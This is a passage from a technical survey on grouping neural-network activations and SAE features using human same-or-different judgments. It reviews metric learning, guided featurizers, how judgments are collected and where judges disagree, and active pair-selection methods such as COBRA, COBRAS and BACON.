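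PCK-means improved with the first few judgments and then levelled off. The learned distance sometimes made the result worse at first, and accuracy recovered only after many more judgments. Bilenko and colleagues suggest that weights learned from few judgments are unreliable. A simpler method, Relevant Component Analysis, did better than MPCK-means when judgments were scarce. It uses only must-links and gives less weight to directions in which must-linked items vary.

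Full matrices greatly improved the results on the wines and two other data sets, mainly where the dimensions were strongly correlated. Separate matrices helped where the clusters had different shapes. But none of the data sets had more than 34 dimensions, and a full matrix for 34 dimensions has 595 free entries, so with 1,000 judgments Bilenko and colleagues had more judgments than entries. A researcher with as many judgments about Gemma 2 2B would have more than 2,600 entries to learn per judgment. Bilenko and colleagues named high-dimensional data as the main problem for future work.

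### Selecting features with a phrase

A diagonal matrix can also contain only zeros and ones, in which case it removes some dimensions and leaves the others unchanged. Clustering with only the relevant SAE features does the same thing.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues did this for documents in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, and recorded each feature's strongest response in the text. To group 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by style of reasoning, they kept the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". This amounts to using a diagonal matrix with 500 ones and 65,036 zeros on its diagonal.

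They then recorded only whether each feature was active. With such a matrix, the squared distance between two documents is the number $m$ of kept features active in exactly one of them. Jiang and colleagues used a slightly different measure, the Jaccard similarity $s/(s+m)$, where $s$ is the number of kept features active in both. Both measures ignore the removed features.

Spectral clustering with the selected features separated solutions that use words such as "first" and "then" from those that use "so" and "since", and from those that give direct calculations. Ordinary text embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time. The reasoning groups were less clear-cut than some of the subject groups. A language model that saw only the groups' descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions in each reasoning group to their original group, compared with 42% to 98% in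 each subject group.

Here the researchers selected features with one phrase instead of learning tens of thousands of weights from pair judgments. They could do this because they could name the property they wanted and a language model had already labelled the features. Pair judgments could still refine such a selection. For example, a phrase could reduce the SAE to 500 features, and a few hundred judgments could then adjust their weights. That ratio of judgments to weights is much closer to the one in the MPCK-means tests.

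### Training a network on the pairs

A linear distance can't recover a concept that depends on a more complicated combination of dimensions. Hsu and Kira (2015), in *Neural network-based clustering using pair-wise constraints*, replaced it with a neural network that takes an image and outputs a probability for each of $k$ clusters. For two images with output distributions $P$ and $Q$, the training loss is

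$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

if the pair has a must-link, and

$$\max(0,\,2-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q))+\max(0,\,2-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P))$$

if it has a cannot-link. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The network therefore learns to put must-linked images in the same cluster and cannot-linked images in different ones. It needs no cluster centres or predefined distance.

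On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, 1,200 judgments on random pairs were enough for the network to reach a purity above 0.9. Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common true class in their cluster. The judgments involved at most 2,400 of the images, or 4%, so they generalised to images that nobody had judged. The network did equally well on new images.

This result doesn't carry over to harder data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Hsu and Kira needed 400,000 judgments, more than 300 times as many, to reach a purity of 0.8. Even then, the network did worse on new photographs because it had overfitted the judgments. Activations may be easier to work with than raw pixels, since the network that produced them has already extracted much of the relevant information, but this experiment didn't test activations.

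Hsu and Kira also reversed some judgments at random. About nine in ten pairs were cannot-links, so reversing 10% of the judgments left about as many false must-links as true ones. They call the method's tolerance to noise reasonable, and found that adding judgments reduced the damage when the error rate was below 10%. The number of clusters allowed mattered little. When they allowed 100 clusters for the ten digits, the network put most images in about ten and left most of the others empty. That would be useful for activations, where nobody knows the number of concepts in advance.

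This flexibility has a drawback for interpretability, because a neural network trained on activations could combine them to compute a concept that the original model never uses. The clusters would then match the judge's concepts, but the new network would have created some of those concepts.

### Reshaping vision models with human similarity judgments

The largest body of human judgments in this area comes from an odd-one-out task. A person sees three images and picks the one that fits least, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Unlike a same-or-different answer, this choice doesn't show whether any two images belong in one group. Given a dog, a cat and a car, a person may pick the car even if they would put dogs and cats in separate groups.

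*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) used 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues started with SigLIP, a vision model trained on images and text, and learned a linear map $x' = Wx + b$ of its representations. They trained the map so that the three similarities within each triplet matched estimates of how likely people were to choose each pair. A penalty kept $W$ close to a multiple of the identity matrix, to preserve the model's fine distinctions between similar objects. This is regularised metric learning. For activations of 2,304 dimensions, $W$ alone would have about 5.3 million entries, so a penalty would still be needed even with this many answers.

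The adjusted model picked the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits the score to about 66.7%. Muttenthaler and colleagues then used this model as a teacher. They ran k-means on its representations of ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs, and built new triplets from two images in one cluster and one in another. They then fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce the teacher's odd-one-out choices on these triplets.

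This comes close to the combination missing from the rest of the literature, because k-means clustered a network's representations using a distance that human judgments had changed. However, the clusters were used to select training examples, not to explain the network.

To test the fine-tuned models, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people. The models' agreement with these answers improved most for broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants.

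| Type of comparison | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |

The models could exceed the agreement between people on broad categories because the researchers scored the models against the majority answer, which individuals often don't give. The new representations were also more useful for other tasks. When the researchers trained classifiers on a single labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set.

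These results show that human judgments about 1,854 images can change how a model represents very different images. They are weaker evidence about what a few hundred judgments could do, because Muttenthaler and colleagues had thousands of times as many.

### Guided Group Featurizers

Researchers can use human labels to train the tool that extracts a model's features, rather than to change the model itself. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, November 2026) takes this approach. It builds on block-sparse featurizers, which resemble SAEs but organise the learned directions into groups. For each activation, the featurizer keeps only the few groups that respond most strongly and adds up their contributions to rebuild the activation. Because a group contains several directions, it can represent a concept that varies in several ways, such as a bird seen from different angles.

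The labels are outlines of objects in photographs, each with a category name. Chang and Krutsylo used 2,000 training images with 75 categories and the activations of DINOv3, a vision model that they left unchanged. They initialised one group per category with the main directions among the activations of the patches covered by the object. After a period of ordinary training, they added two goals alongside accurate reconstruction. For each category, one group has to reproduce the difference between the average activation on the object and the average on its surroundings, and one group, possibly a different one, has to respond more strongly on the object than elsewhere.

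Like other labels, outlines determine the judgments for many pairs at once. Outlines of 100 patches of baseball gloves and 100 patches of bats imply 9,900 must-links and 10,000 cannot-links. Outlines also come with a name for each concept, so the researchers can assign a group to it before guided training begins. Pair judgments don't include names, so a version trained on pairs would need a way to determine which group each answer concerns.

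To measure whether the groups were coherent, Chang and Krutsylo took the six images with the strongest responses for each group and formed three pairs. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol then judged whether the marked regions in each pair shared a specific meaning, such as an object part or a material. This study therefore used pair judgments for testing instead of training. The researchers also withheld the labels for about half the categories at a time and measured how many images of those categories a single group could detect, at a false-positive rate of about 5%.

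| Method, with 75 groups | Coherent pairs, all labels | Coherent pairs, half the categories withheld | Images of withheld categories detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGF | 93.4% | 79.9% | 66.1% |
| Same object goals, standard start | 67.9% | 72.8% | 59.2% |
| No labels | 59.9% | 60.4% | 57.2% |

SLiCS, an earlier method that learns a separate set of directions for each labelled category, reached 83.4% coherence with all the labels. The results on withheld categories are the most relevant to pair judgments, which would also cover only some of a network's concepts. GGF detected 9 percentage points more of the images from withheld categories than the featurizer without labels did, so some of the benefit extended beyond the labelled concepts. The test was imperfect because objects from these categories could appear in the training images, and the researchers used the categories' labels afterwards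 to choose the best group.

Guidance made the groups easier to recognise, but it also made the reconstructions slightly less accurate. With 4,096 groups, GGF roughly doubled the share of object information that a single group captured, from 21.4% to 42.8%, while the share of activation variance it explained fell from 80.4% to 76.9%.

### Whose concepts the distance describes

A sufficiently flexible learned distance can reproduce a judge's concepts even if the network doesn't use them. If a judge groups whales with fish, the distance can shrink every direction in which the network separates the two. The resulting cluster reflects the judge's concept, but a researcher could wrongly attribute it to the network. Checking that the cluster agrees with the judgments can't expose this mistake, because the distance was fitted to them.

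The methods differ in how much of the original network they preserve. A diagonal or full matrix with no zero weights keeps all the information in the activations, and the researcher can undo it. A matrix with zeros discards information but leaves the network unchanged, as GGF does when it trains a new featurizer. Fine-tuning changes the network. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models trained in different ways had dissimilar representations before fine-tuning and much more similar ones afterwards. This helps someone who wants models to represent the world as people do, but it removes differences that an interpretability researcher may want to find.

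In one of their examples, an image classifier called ViT-B originally represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, it represented them more like other animals. Most judges would give a cannot-link between a lizard and a plant, and a distance learned from that answer would separate them too. But a researcher who wants to know why the original model confuses a lizard with a leaf needs the cluster that combines them, which the learned distance would lose.

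## Collecting same-or-different judgments from people

All these methods start from a list of same-or-different judgments. People can't tell whether two activations or features belong together by looking at 2,304 numbers for each, so researchers show them text or pictures that represent each one. The choice of text or pictures and the wording of the question can change the answer.

The studies on collecting judgments each cover only part of the method. In several, people judged or grouped parts of a network, but their answers didn't guide a clustering algorithm. In another, people's answers to questions about birdsong recordings guided the clustering, but there was no network to interpret.

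### What the judge sees

The obvious way to show someone an activation is to display the input that produced it, such as a sentence with one word highlighted. Showing a feature takes more information. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Dallas example in *Circuit Tracing*. They labeled each feature by looking at excerpts on which it responds, the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the other features it connects to. Features in early layers, which tend to respond to particular words, and features in late layers, which tend to promote particular words, were easy to label. Features in the middle layers were harder. The team sometimes started from automatically written descriptions, but generally found human labels more reliable.

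Suppose a judge compares a feature that responds to "Texas" with one that makes the model output "Texas". The second feature is active just before the word appears, so in "She was born in Texas" it is active on "in". The answers in the table are guesses at what a careful judge would say, not experimental results.

| What the judge sees | "Are these about the same subject?" | "Do these do the same job in the model?" |
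|---|---|---|
| Excerpts without highlighting | Yes | Yes |
| Excerpts with the active word highlighted | Yes | Probably not, because the highlight falls on "Texas" for one feature and on the word before it for the other |
| Promoted tokens only | Unclear, since the first feature might promote "Austin" and "Houston" | No |
| The labels "Texas" and "say Texas" | Yes | No |

Labels are the quickest to read, but a judge who sees only labels relies on the labeler's decisions. If the labeler had called both features "Texas", the judge could not tell them apart.

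The excerpts that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead judges. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, they put one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A judge who saw only that feature's top excerpts would probably have answered "different".

Some judgments hold only for one prompt, so a judge needs to see the prompt that the groups are supposed to explain. In "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because the acronym depends only on the word's first letter. For a prompt about capitalisation, the same three features might belong in different groups.

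### How fine "same" should be

Features for Dallas and Houston belong together if the groups are states, but not if they are cities. Features for Dallas and Atlanta belong together only if the groups are as broad as "places". A judge who switches to broader or narrower groups halfway through will give contradictory answers without making a mistake on any single pair.

The researcher could ask "Are these in the same US state?", but only after deciding that states are the concept to look for. This gives up the advantage of not needing a list of concepts beforehand. Showing the judge a few example pairs, already labeled same or different at the intended level of detail, might be a reasonable compromise.

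Looking inside the network doesn't determine how broad a concept should be either. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) clustered the pictures that most strongly activate individual neurons in an image classifier. For one neuron, they got separate groups for general underwater scenes and scuba divers, but a single underwater group when they raised the distance at which clusters merge.

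Language models also seem to represent concepts at several levels of generality at once. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, searched the open model Pythia 12B for neurons whose activity distinguishes sentences about a concept from other sentences. Of the neurons that did this for all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% also did it for "animal". A person judging whether two examples belong to the same group could reasonably answer at the level of "dog" or of "animal".

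Asking people to rate how similar two items are postpones the decision about how broad each concept should be, because a researcher must later choose a cut-off to turn the ratings into must-links. Fedzechkina and colleagues used word pairs that people had rated for similarity, and found that the ratings correlated at 0.79 with how many neurons the two words shared, compared with a correlation of 0.84 between people. This is encouraging, although the raters were judging words, not neurons.

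Judges also need a way to answer "cannot tell". Suppose someone is unsure about 20 of 100 pairs and would guess right half the time. Forcing them to answer adds ten correct judgments and ten false ones, and one false must-link can merge two large groups through transitive closure. Skipping those pairs loses only the ten correct judgments.

Judges would probably use this option often for features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a language model that grouped features for 100 questions about capitals left about 40% of the transcoder features and 78% of the neurons without a group. It would help to record whether the judge couldn't make sense of a feature or understood both features and still couldn't decide. More excerpts might help in the first case, and a clearer question might help in the second.

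### Judging clusters of BERT activations

Among existing work on activations, the BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues comes closest to collecting same-or-different judgments. Three annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, along with the sentences the words came from. They first decided whether the cluster was meaningful. If it was, they named it, putting meaning ahead of grammar and grammar ahead of anything else. A similar order of priorities would also help people judge pairs, because they would know which criterion to follow when two conflict.

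The question about combining clusters is in effect a must-link question. Annotators saw the cluster next to its sibling in the Ward tree. They were asked this question only if the algorithm had identified a sibling, which is presumably why it has fewer answers. They could answer "don't know or can't judge" to either question.

| Question | Final answer "yes" | Annotators' average agreement with the final answer | Average kappa |
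|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster meaningful? | 243 of 279 (87%) | 91.7% | 0.61 |
| Can the two clusters be combined? | 142 of 187 (76%) | 82.1% | 0.64 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The first question has higher raw agreement but a slightly lower kappa, because people who nearly always answer "yes" often agree by chance.

These figures probably overstate how well two people would agree, because Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator with a final answer reached by resolving the annotators' disagreements. Even so, individual annotators differed from that answer on about 18% of the questions about combining clusters.

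Dalvi and colleagues also tried to extend the labels to new text. They first assigned each new word to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. COP-K-means and PCK-means may have the same problem, since they also rely on distances to centres. A classifier trained on the clusters did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data. They kept only its most confident assignments, which labelled nearly a million words with 174 concepts.

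In *ConceptX*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) turned the procedure into a platform that other researchers can use for their own models. It adds a web search for unfamiliar words and automatic labels for clusters that match known categories, such as parts of speech. They used it on models trained to detect sentiment and hate speech, and found clusters of negative and toxic words. They also describe the BERT annotators as six linguists, whereas Dalvi and colleagues mention three.

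The automatic labels save work, but they could influence the answers. An annotator who sees "adjective" above a cluster may stop looking for what else the words have in common. Alam and colleagues didn't compare answers given with and without the labels.

### Grouping features into supernodes by hand

Researchers already make same-group judgments when they group features into supernodes. After Ameisen and colleagues removed the less important nodes from the diagram of a model's computation, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remained. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a typical workflow in which a researcher inspects activations across dozens of contexts. It estimates that partial automation cuts the initial analysis from hours to minutes.

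A graph of 300 nodes has 44,850 pairs, so researchers build the groups directly instead of judging each pair. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that respond in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output or have similar connections, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They generally wanted the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. They tried clustering the features by direction and by their connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

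Pair judgments suit grouping that has no single formula, but the lack of a formula also makes the groups hard to evaluate. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had established what makes a good supernode, because earlier grouping was entirely manual. They had to choose their own criteria before automating the task. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* has since reported that supernodes made by a language model scored as well as human ones on automated measures of interpretability.

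Pair questions should show the token along with each feature, because a node in these diagrams is a feature at a particular token. Judges should also finish their answers before anyone measures the effect of suppressing a group, just as Lindsey and colleagues fixed their manual labels and groups before measuring it. Judges who already knew the results could adjust the groups to fit, even unintentionally.

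### Marking image patches in ConceptExtract

In ConceptExtract, a system that Zhao and colleagues built for image networks, the user labels examples of one concept at a time instead of judging pairs. The user sees a map that places image patches with similar activations close together. Colours can show where the image network makes mistakes. The user marks a few patches with and without the chosen concept, cropping them if necessary. A small network then learns the concept from the patches' activations and scores the other patches. The user corrects the small network's confident mistakes and retrains it. In one example, each round of training took about 50 seconds.

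In the standard setup, the user labels ten positive and ten negative patches, then adds four of each per round for three more rounds, for a total of 44 labels. Each pair of positive patches gives a must-link, for 231 in total, and each pair of one positive and one negative patch gives a cannot-link, for 484 in total. Pairs of negative patches get no link, since one may show a tree and the other a wall.

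How well this worked depended on the activations. Zhao and colleagues tested several concepts on a network that finds lost cargo on roads. For "bobby cars", a kind of toy car, about 40% of the 50 highest-scoring patches were correct, and for "dogs" about half. With activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier, the figures rose to about 70% and 90%. The road network had only learned to separate cargo from road and background, so its activations carried less information about the kind of cargo, and better judges couldn't have made up for that.

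The system's most useful finding was that the cargo network did worse on pictures containing shadows. The network sometimes missed objects under trees, so Zhao and colleagues chose to train a "shadow" concept, which they used to confirm the weakness. After they added artificial shadows to the training pictures, the overlap between the predicted and true cargo areas rose from 50.6% to 53.1%, and from 57.4% to 58.6% for a second network.

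There is much less evidence about how other people would use the system. Zhao and colleagues walked one computer vision expert through it on a video call, then interviewed him. He thought it had great potential for collecting similar failures. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the interface help most.

### When judges disagree

In *Leveraging Subjective Human Annotation for Clustering Historic Newspaper Articles*, Dutta, Chan and colleagues (2012) asked six people to sort the same 25 articles from an 1894 newspaper into broad categories of their own. The annotators came up with between 8 and 14 categories. They all agreed that seven articles were about politics and one was about medicine, but there was no agreement on eleven others. One of these reported that President Cleveland had gone squirrel hunting, and annotators filed it under politics, sports and entertainment,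 among other categories.

Part of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the articles. Three annotators divided politics into smaller categories, such as elections and nominations. Dividing the seven political articles can change up to 21 of the 300 pair judgments, even though everyone agrees that all seven are political.

Dutta and colleagues derived must-links and cannot-links from each annotator's categories and ran PCK-means separately for each annotator. PCK-means needed more than 200 of the 300 possible pairs to reproduce an annotator's own grouping exactly. Keeping annotators separate preserves real differences of opinion, but each annotator then has to supply enough answers for a whole clustering.

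Combining judges by majority vote can produce inconsistent groups even when each judge is consistent. Suppose three people compare features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Texas". The first separates features that respond to places from features that produce words, so only "Dallas" and "Texas" go together. The second separates cities from states, so only "Texas" and "say Texas" go together. The third groups all three because they relate to Texas. The majority then places "Texas" in the same group as each of the other two features, but places "Dallas" and "say Texas" in different groups.

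| Judge | "Dallas" and "Texas" | "Texas" and "say Texas" | "Dallas" and "say Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by function | Same | Different | Different |
| Separates cities from states | Different | Same | Different |
| Groups by connection to Texas | Same | Same | Same |
| Majority | Same | Same | Different |

Each person is consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. COP-K-means could not satisfy them all, and PCK-means would have to violate at least one. The contradiction arises because the judges were answering different questions, and changing the penalties wouldn't address that. The researcher would do better to reword the question or cluster once for each criterion.

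One judge can produce the same pattern. A feature for the Texas Rangers baseball team belongs with "Texas" and with "baseball", but those two don't belong together. All three answers are sensible, but they conflict because the algorithm allows each item only one group. One of Dutta and colleagues' annotators gave some articles several categories, and the researchers picked one category at random for each of those articles. When they used each annotator's categories to choose starting centres for k-means, the clusters matched that annotator's grouping better, except in this person's case. They suspect the random choices caused this.

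### Triplets, names and piles

Some researchers ask about three items at a time. In *Discriminative Clustering with Relative Constraints*, Pei, Fern and colleagues (2015) used the question "Is A more similar to B than to C?" A "yes" means that A and B share a group and C is outside it, and a "no" means that A and C share a group and B is outside it. "Don't know" covers everything else, such as three items from one group or from three different groups. With an odd-one-out question, like the one Muttenthaler and colleagues used for images, people have to choose an item even in those cases.

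Pei and colleagues also calculated how much an answer reveals about the groups. If there are $K$ groups of equal size, the items are random and the judge is always right, an answer about a pair carries

$$\log_2 K-\left(1-\frac1K\right)\log_2(K-1)$$

bits of information. With $q=(K-1)/K^2$, which is the probability of a "yes", an answer about a triplet carries

$$-2q\log_2 q-(1-2q)\log_2(1-2q)$$

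bits. Naming an item's group from a known list carries $\log_2 K$ bits.

| Number of groups | Pair | Triplet | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 3.81 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 6.00 |

With many groups, nearly every random pair is "different" and nearly every random triplet is "don't know", so the answers reveal little. Triplets reveal slightly more per item. With 64 groups, six items yield 0.46 bits as two triplets and 0.35 bits as three pairs. But naming one item's group gives as much information as about 52 answers about random pairs. Choosing the pairs well can narrow this gap, though a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit.

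Pei and colleagues then tested the questions on six people with no experience of the data. The items were 2,601 snippets of birdsong from 14 groups, shown as spectrograms (pictures of sound). Each person judged 225 random pairs and 150 random triplets, so each task involved 450 spectrograms. People answered 91% of the pair questions and 89% of the triplet questions correctly.

People were less accurate when they answered "same" than when they answered "different", which the overall figure for pairs doesn't show. They answered "same" about 53 times on average, and about 11 of those answers were wrong. At that rate, a set of 20 must-links would be entirely correct only about 1% of the time, assuming independent errors. "Different" answers were right 94% of the time. A researcher with judges like these should probably give must-links less weight than cannot-links, and shouldn't treat either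 as a hard constraint.

Triplets weren't clearly more reliable. People almost never confused "yes" with "no", but about 17% of their definite answers were wrong, mostly because the correct answer was "don't know". They also chose "don't know" for about a fifth of the triplets that had a definite answer, perhaps because they were unsure.

This study is also a rare test of clustering with real human judgments. The scores are pairwise F1, as in the MPCK-means tests.

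| Method | Human judgments | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | None | 0.652 |
| Xing and colleagues' learned distance | 225 pairs | 0.644 |
| Information-Theoretic Metric Learning | 225 pairs | 0.635 |
| LSML, which learns a distance from triplets | 150 triplets | 0.641 |
| Pei and colleagues' method | None | 0.518 |
| Pei and colleagues' method | 150 triplets | 0.762 |

Neither method that used the human pair judgments did better than plain k-means. Triplets helped a great deal with Pei and colleagues' own method, which allows for wrong answers. But LSML and two other triplet methods scored below k-means, so asking about triplets instead of pairs doesn't explain the improvement. Pei and colleagues didn't test COP-K-means or PCK-means, so soft constraints might have made better use of the pairs. Leaving out the "don't know" answers made almost no difference to their method, although those answers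 had helped when they came from the true labels.

Pei and colleagues don't report how long the answers took. Dutta and colleagues' annotators took between 45 minutes and two hours to sort 25 articles, or roughly two to five minutes per article. Sorting 25 articles gives a same-or-different judgment for all 300 pairs, an average of 9 to 24 seconds per pair. Asking about every pair separately would save time only if people could read and compare two articles faster than that.

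The tests of ACE showed that people recognise a group more reliably than they agree on a name for it. Sorting a small batch of items into unnamed piles avoids the need to agree on names and still gives a same-or-different judgment for every pair in the batch. Asking people to compare items from different batches could then establish which piles belong together.

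## Choosing which pairs to ask about

Suppose a researcher wants to group 585 features, which form 170,820 pairs. If there are 100 equal groups, each feature shares a group with about five of the other 584, so about one random pair in 120 is a must-link. Five hundred random questions would produce about four must-links and 496 cannot-links.

A better approach, active selection, is to choose each question based on the answers so far and the distances between items. The experiments on it mostly used data other than neural activations, with answers generated from known labels. They provide evidence about how to choose questions and cluster the items, but not about how people judge pairs. One data set consisted of a network's activations, but the researchers weren't trying to interpret the network.

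### Explore and Consolidate

Basu and colleagues choose questions for PCK-means in two phases. The Explore phase looks for at least one item from each of the $K$ groups:

1. Pick a random item to start the first neighbourhood.
2. Find the item farthest from every item already in a neighbourhood.
3. Ask whether it belongs with a random member of each neighbourhood in turn. If the judge says yes, add it to that neighbourhood. If the judge says no every time, use it to start a new one.
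4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ neighbourhoods.

The Consolidate phase then picks random items that are not yet in a neighbourhood. For each item, it asks the judge whether the item belongs with one member of each neighbourhood, starting with the nearest, until the judge says yes. After $K-1$ "no" answers, only one neighbourhood is left, so placing an item never takes more than $K-1$ questions.

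In the earlier example, with features at 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7, suppose the judge's groups are {0, 1}, {4} and {6, 7}. If Explore starts at 0, it next picks 7 and then 4, and three answers of "different" establish the three groups. Consolidate then places the features at 1 and 6 with one question each, so five answers settle all ten pairs.

Explore picks items that are far apart because they are likely to come from different groups. Basu and colleagues prove that this works well if the groups are separate balls of equal density. In that case, if the smallest group contains 1% of the items, Explore finds every group after picking at most 100 items. Picking at random would take longer, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

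Basu and colleagues compared this method with random pairs on four collections of texts and the iris flower data set, scoring only held-out items. The chosen questions gave better results on every data set, especially the texts. In another test on one of the text collections, Explore alone beat random pairs, and adding Consolidate improved the results further. Most of the tests went up to 1,000 questions, though Basu and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect even that many answers from a user.

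Explore would probably work less well on activations, because the farthest item is often an outlier, such as a feature that responds only to a stray formatting code. The judge would correctly say that the outlier belongs with nothing else, so it would take one of the $K$ places, and Explore could stop before finding one of the real groups. When Consolidate later picked a feature from the missing group, the judge would say no $K-1$ times, and the algorithm would put the feature in the remaining neighbourhood without asking. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that Explore is sensitive to outliers and suggest choosing distant items only from dense regions, but they didn't test this.

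The method also requires $K$. When $K$ is unknown, Basu and colleagues recommend continuing with Explore alone, which cannot detect when it has found every group. Explore also adds items to the groups more slowly than Consolidate, and the distant items it selects give poorer estimates of the group centres.

### COBRA merges small groups

*COBRA* (Van Craenendonck, Dumančić and Blockeel, 2017) avoids both the search for outliers and the need to know $K$. It first runs k-means with far more clusters than expected, producing small groups called super-instances, each represented by its most central item. It then queries the two closest representatives whose relation is still unknown. If they belong together, COBRA merges their groups. If they don't, it records a cannot-link that covers every pair of items across the two groups. It stops when every two remaining groups have a cannot-link between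 them.

For example, k-means might produce four small groups of features, one each for Dallas, Houston, Atlanta and Savannah. If the judge is grouping by state, COBRA could ask whether Dallas belongs with Houston and whether Atlanta belongs with Savannah, merge both pairs, then ask whether Houston belongs with Atlanta. Those three answers determine all six pairs of small groups, however many features each group contains.

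With $N_S$ small groups and $N_C$ final groups, COBRA needs at least about

$$N_S-N_C+\frac{N_C(N_C-1)}{2}$$

questions. The first part, $N_S-N_C$, counts the merges, and the fraction counts the answers that confirm that the final groups all differ. COBRA achieves this number if no small group is mixed and representatives that belong together are always closer than those that don't. In the worst case, it has to ask about every pair of representatives, which takes $N_S(N_S-1)/2$ questions.

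The table shows how much each part of the method saves. The methods in the middle two columns always recover the correct grouping, while COBRA may not.

| Data set | Items | All pairs | Skipping implied answers | Also asking closest pairs first | COBRA, 25 small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 147 | 10,731 | 409 | 155 | 34 |
| Skin diseases | 358 | 63,903 | 1,660 | 379 | 42 |
| Handwritten 3s, 8s and 9s | 1,151 | 661,825 | 3,380 | 1,164 | 54 |

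Van Craenendonck and colleagues tested COBRA on 21 clustering tasks, scoring held-out items by the adjusted Rand index. With 50 small groups, COBRA beat MPCK-means on 13 or 17 tasks, depending on how questions were selected for MPCK-means. Both methods used the same number of questions, but MPCK-means was also given the correct number of clusters, which COBRA usually found on its own.

Four of the tasks used Inception-V3 activations for 624 photographs of 20 people. The tasks were to group the same activations by person, by pose, by expression and by whether the person wore sunglasses. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem, because one set of activations can be grouped in several ways and the answers about pairs determine which grouping to produce. However, the win counts combine these four tasks with the other 17, so they don't show the results for these four alone.

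COBRA assumes that some items stay together in every grouping a user might want, such as photographs of one person in one pose. This may hold for SAE features, since Klotz and colleagues found that the features that best match an attribute often duplicate one another. If it does, a judge can move a whole set of near-duplicates with one answer.

The assumption fails when a small group mixes two concepts, and COBRA can't correct the error because it never splits a group. Using more small groups reduces the problem but requires more questions. *COBRAS* (Van Craenendonck, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which COBRA produces the wrong result with ten small groups and the right one with 100. The right result takes COBRA 103 questions, while the paper's new algorithm, also called COBRAS, needs 36.

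COBRAS starts with all the items in one group and repeatedly splits the largest of its small groups. To decide how many pieces to make, it divides the group in two and asks the judge whether the central items of the halves belong together. If the judge says "different", it divides one of the halves again, and continues until the judge says "same". It then uses COBRA's merging step to decide where the new pieces belong. The researcher gets a rough grouping early and can keep refining it. COBRA did slightly better than COBRAS when the number of small groups was chosen to suit the number of questions, but researchers often don't know in advance how many questions a judge will answer.

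### Asking where plausible groupings disagree

Both algorithms treat every answer as correct and use it to infer many others, so one wrong answer can lead to many wrong inferences. *Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise* (Patron, Leiber and Puolamäki, 2026) describes BACON, which estimates the judge's error rate and the number of groups as it runs. It generates many possible groupings, favouring those that keep near neighbours together and agree with most of the answers. A later answer can therefore outweigh an earlier mistake.

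BACON asks about the pair on which these groupings are most evenly divided. If nearly all of them put "Dallas" with "Houston", the answer would reveal little. If half put "Texas Instruments" with Texas and half put it with electronics companies, the answer would rule out many of them. Let $\rho$ be the share of groupings that put a pair together and $\epsilon$ the judge's error rate. The probability that the judge says "same" is roughly

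$$p=\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\rho$$

and BACON picks the pair with $p$ closest to one half. Errors limit how much even the best question can reveal. An answer carries at most 0.53 bits if 10% of answers are wrong, and 0.28 bits if 20% are.

Patron and colleagues compared methods after 100 answers, 10% of them wrong. BACON first compressed each data set into 50 small groups, which limited the score it could reach. The last column gives that limit. All scores are adjusted Rand indices.

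| Data set (true groups) | BACON, no answers | BACON, random pairs | BACON, chosen pairs | COBRAS | Limit for BACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wines (3) | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| BBC news (5) | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Glass fragments (6) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

Choosing the pairs made little difference with two or three groups but a large difference with five or more. Researchers usually look for dozens of concepts in a network, so they would have good reason to choose the pairs. On the digits, COBRAS with 100 answers, some of them wrong, did worse than BACON with none. On the glass fragments, mixed small groups limited BACON's score to 0.51, whatever answers it received.

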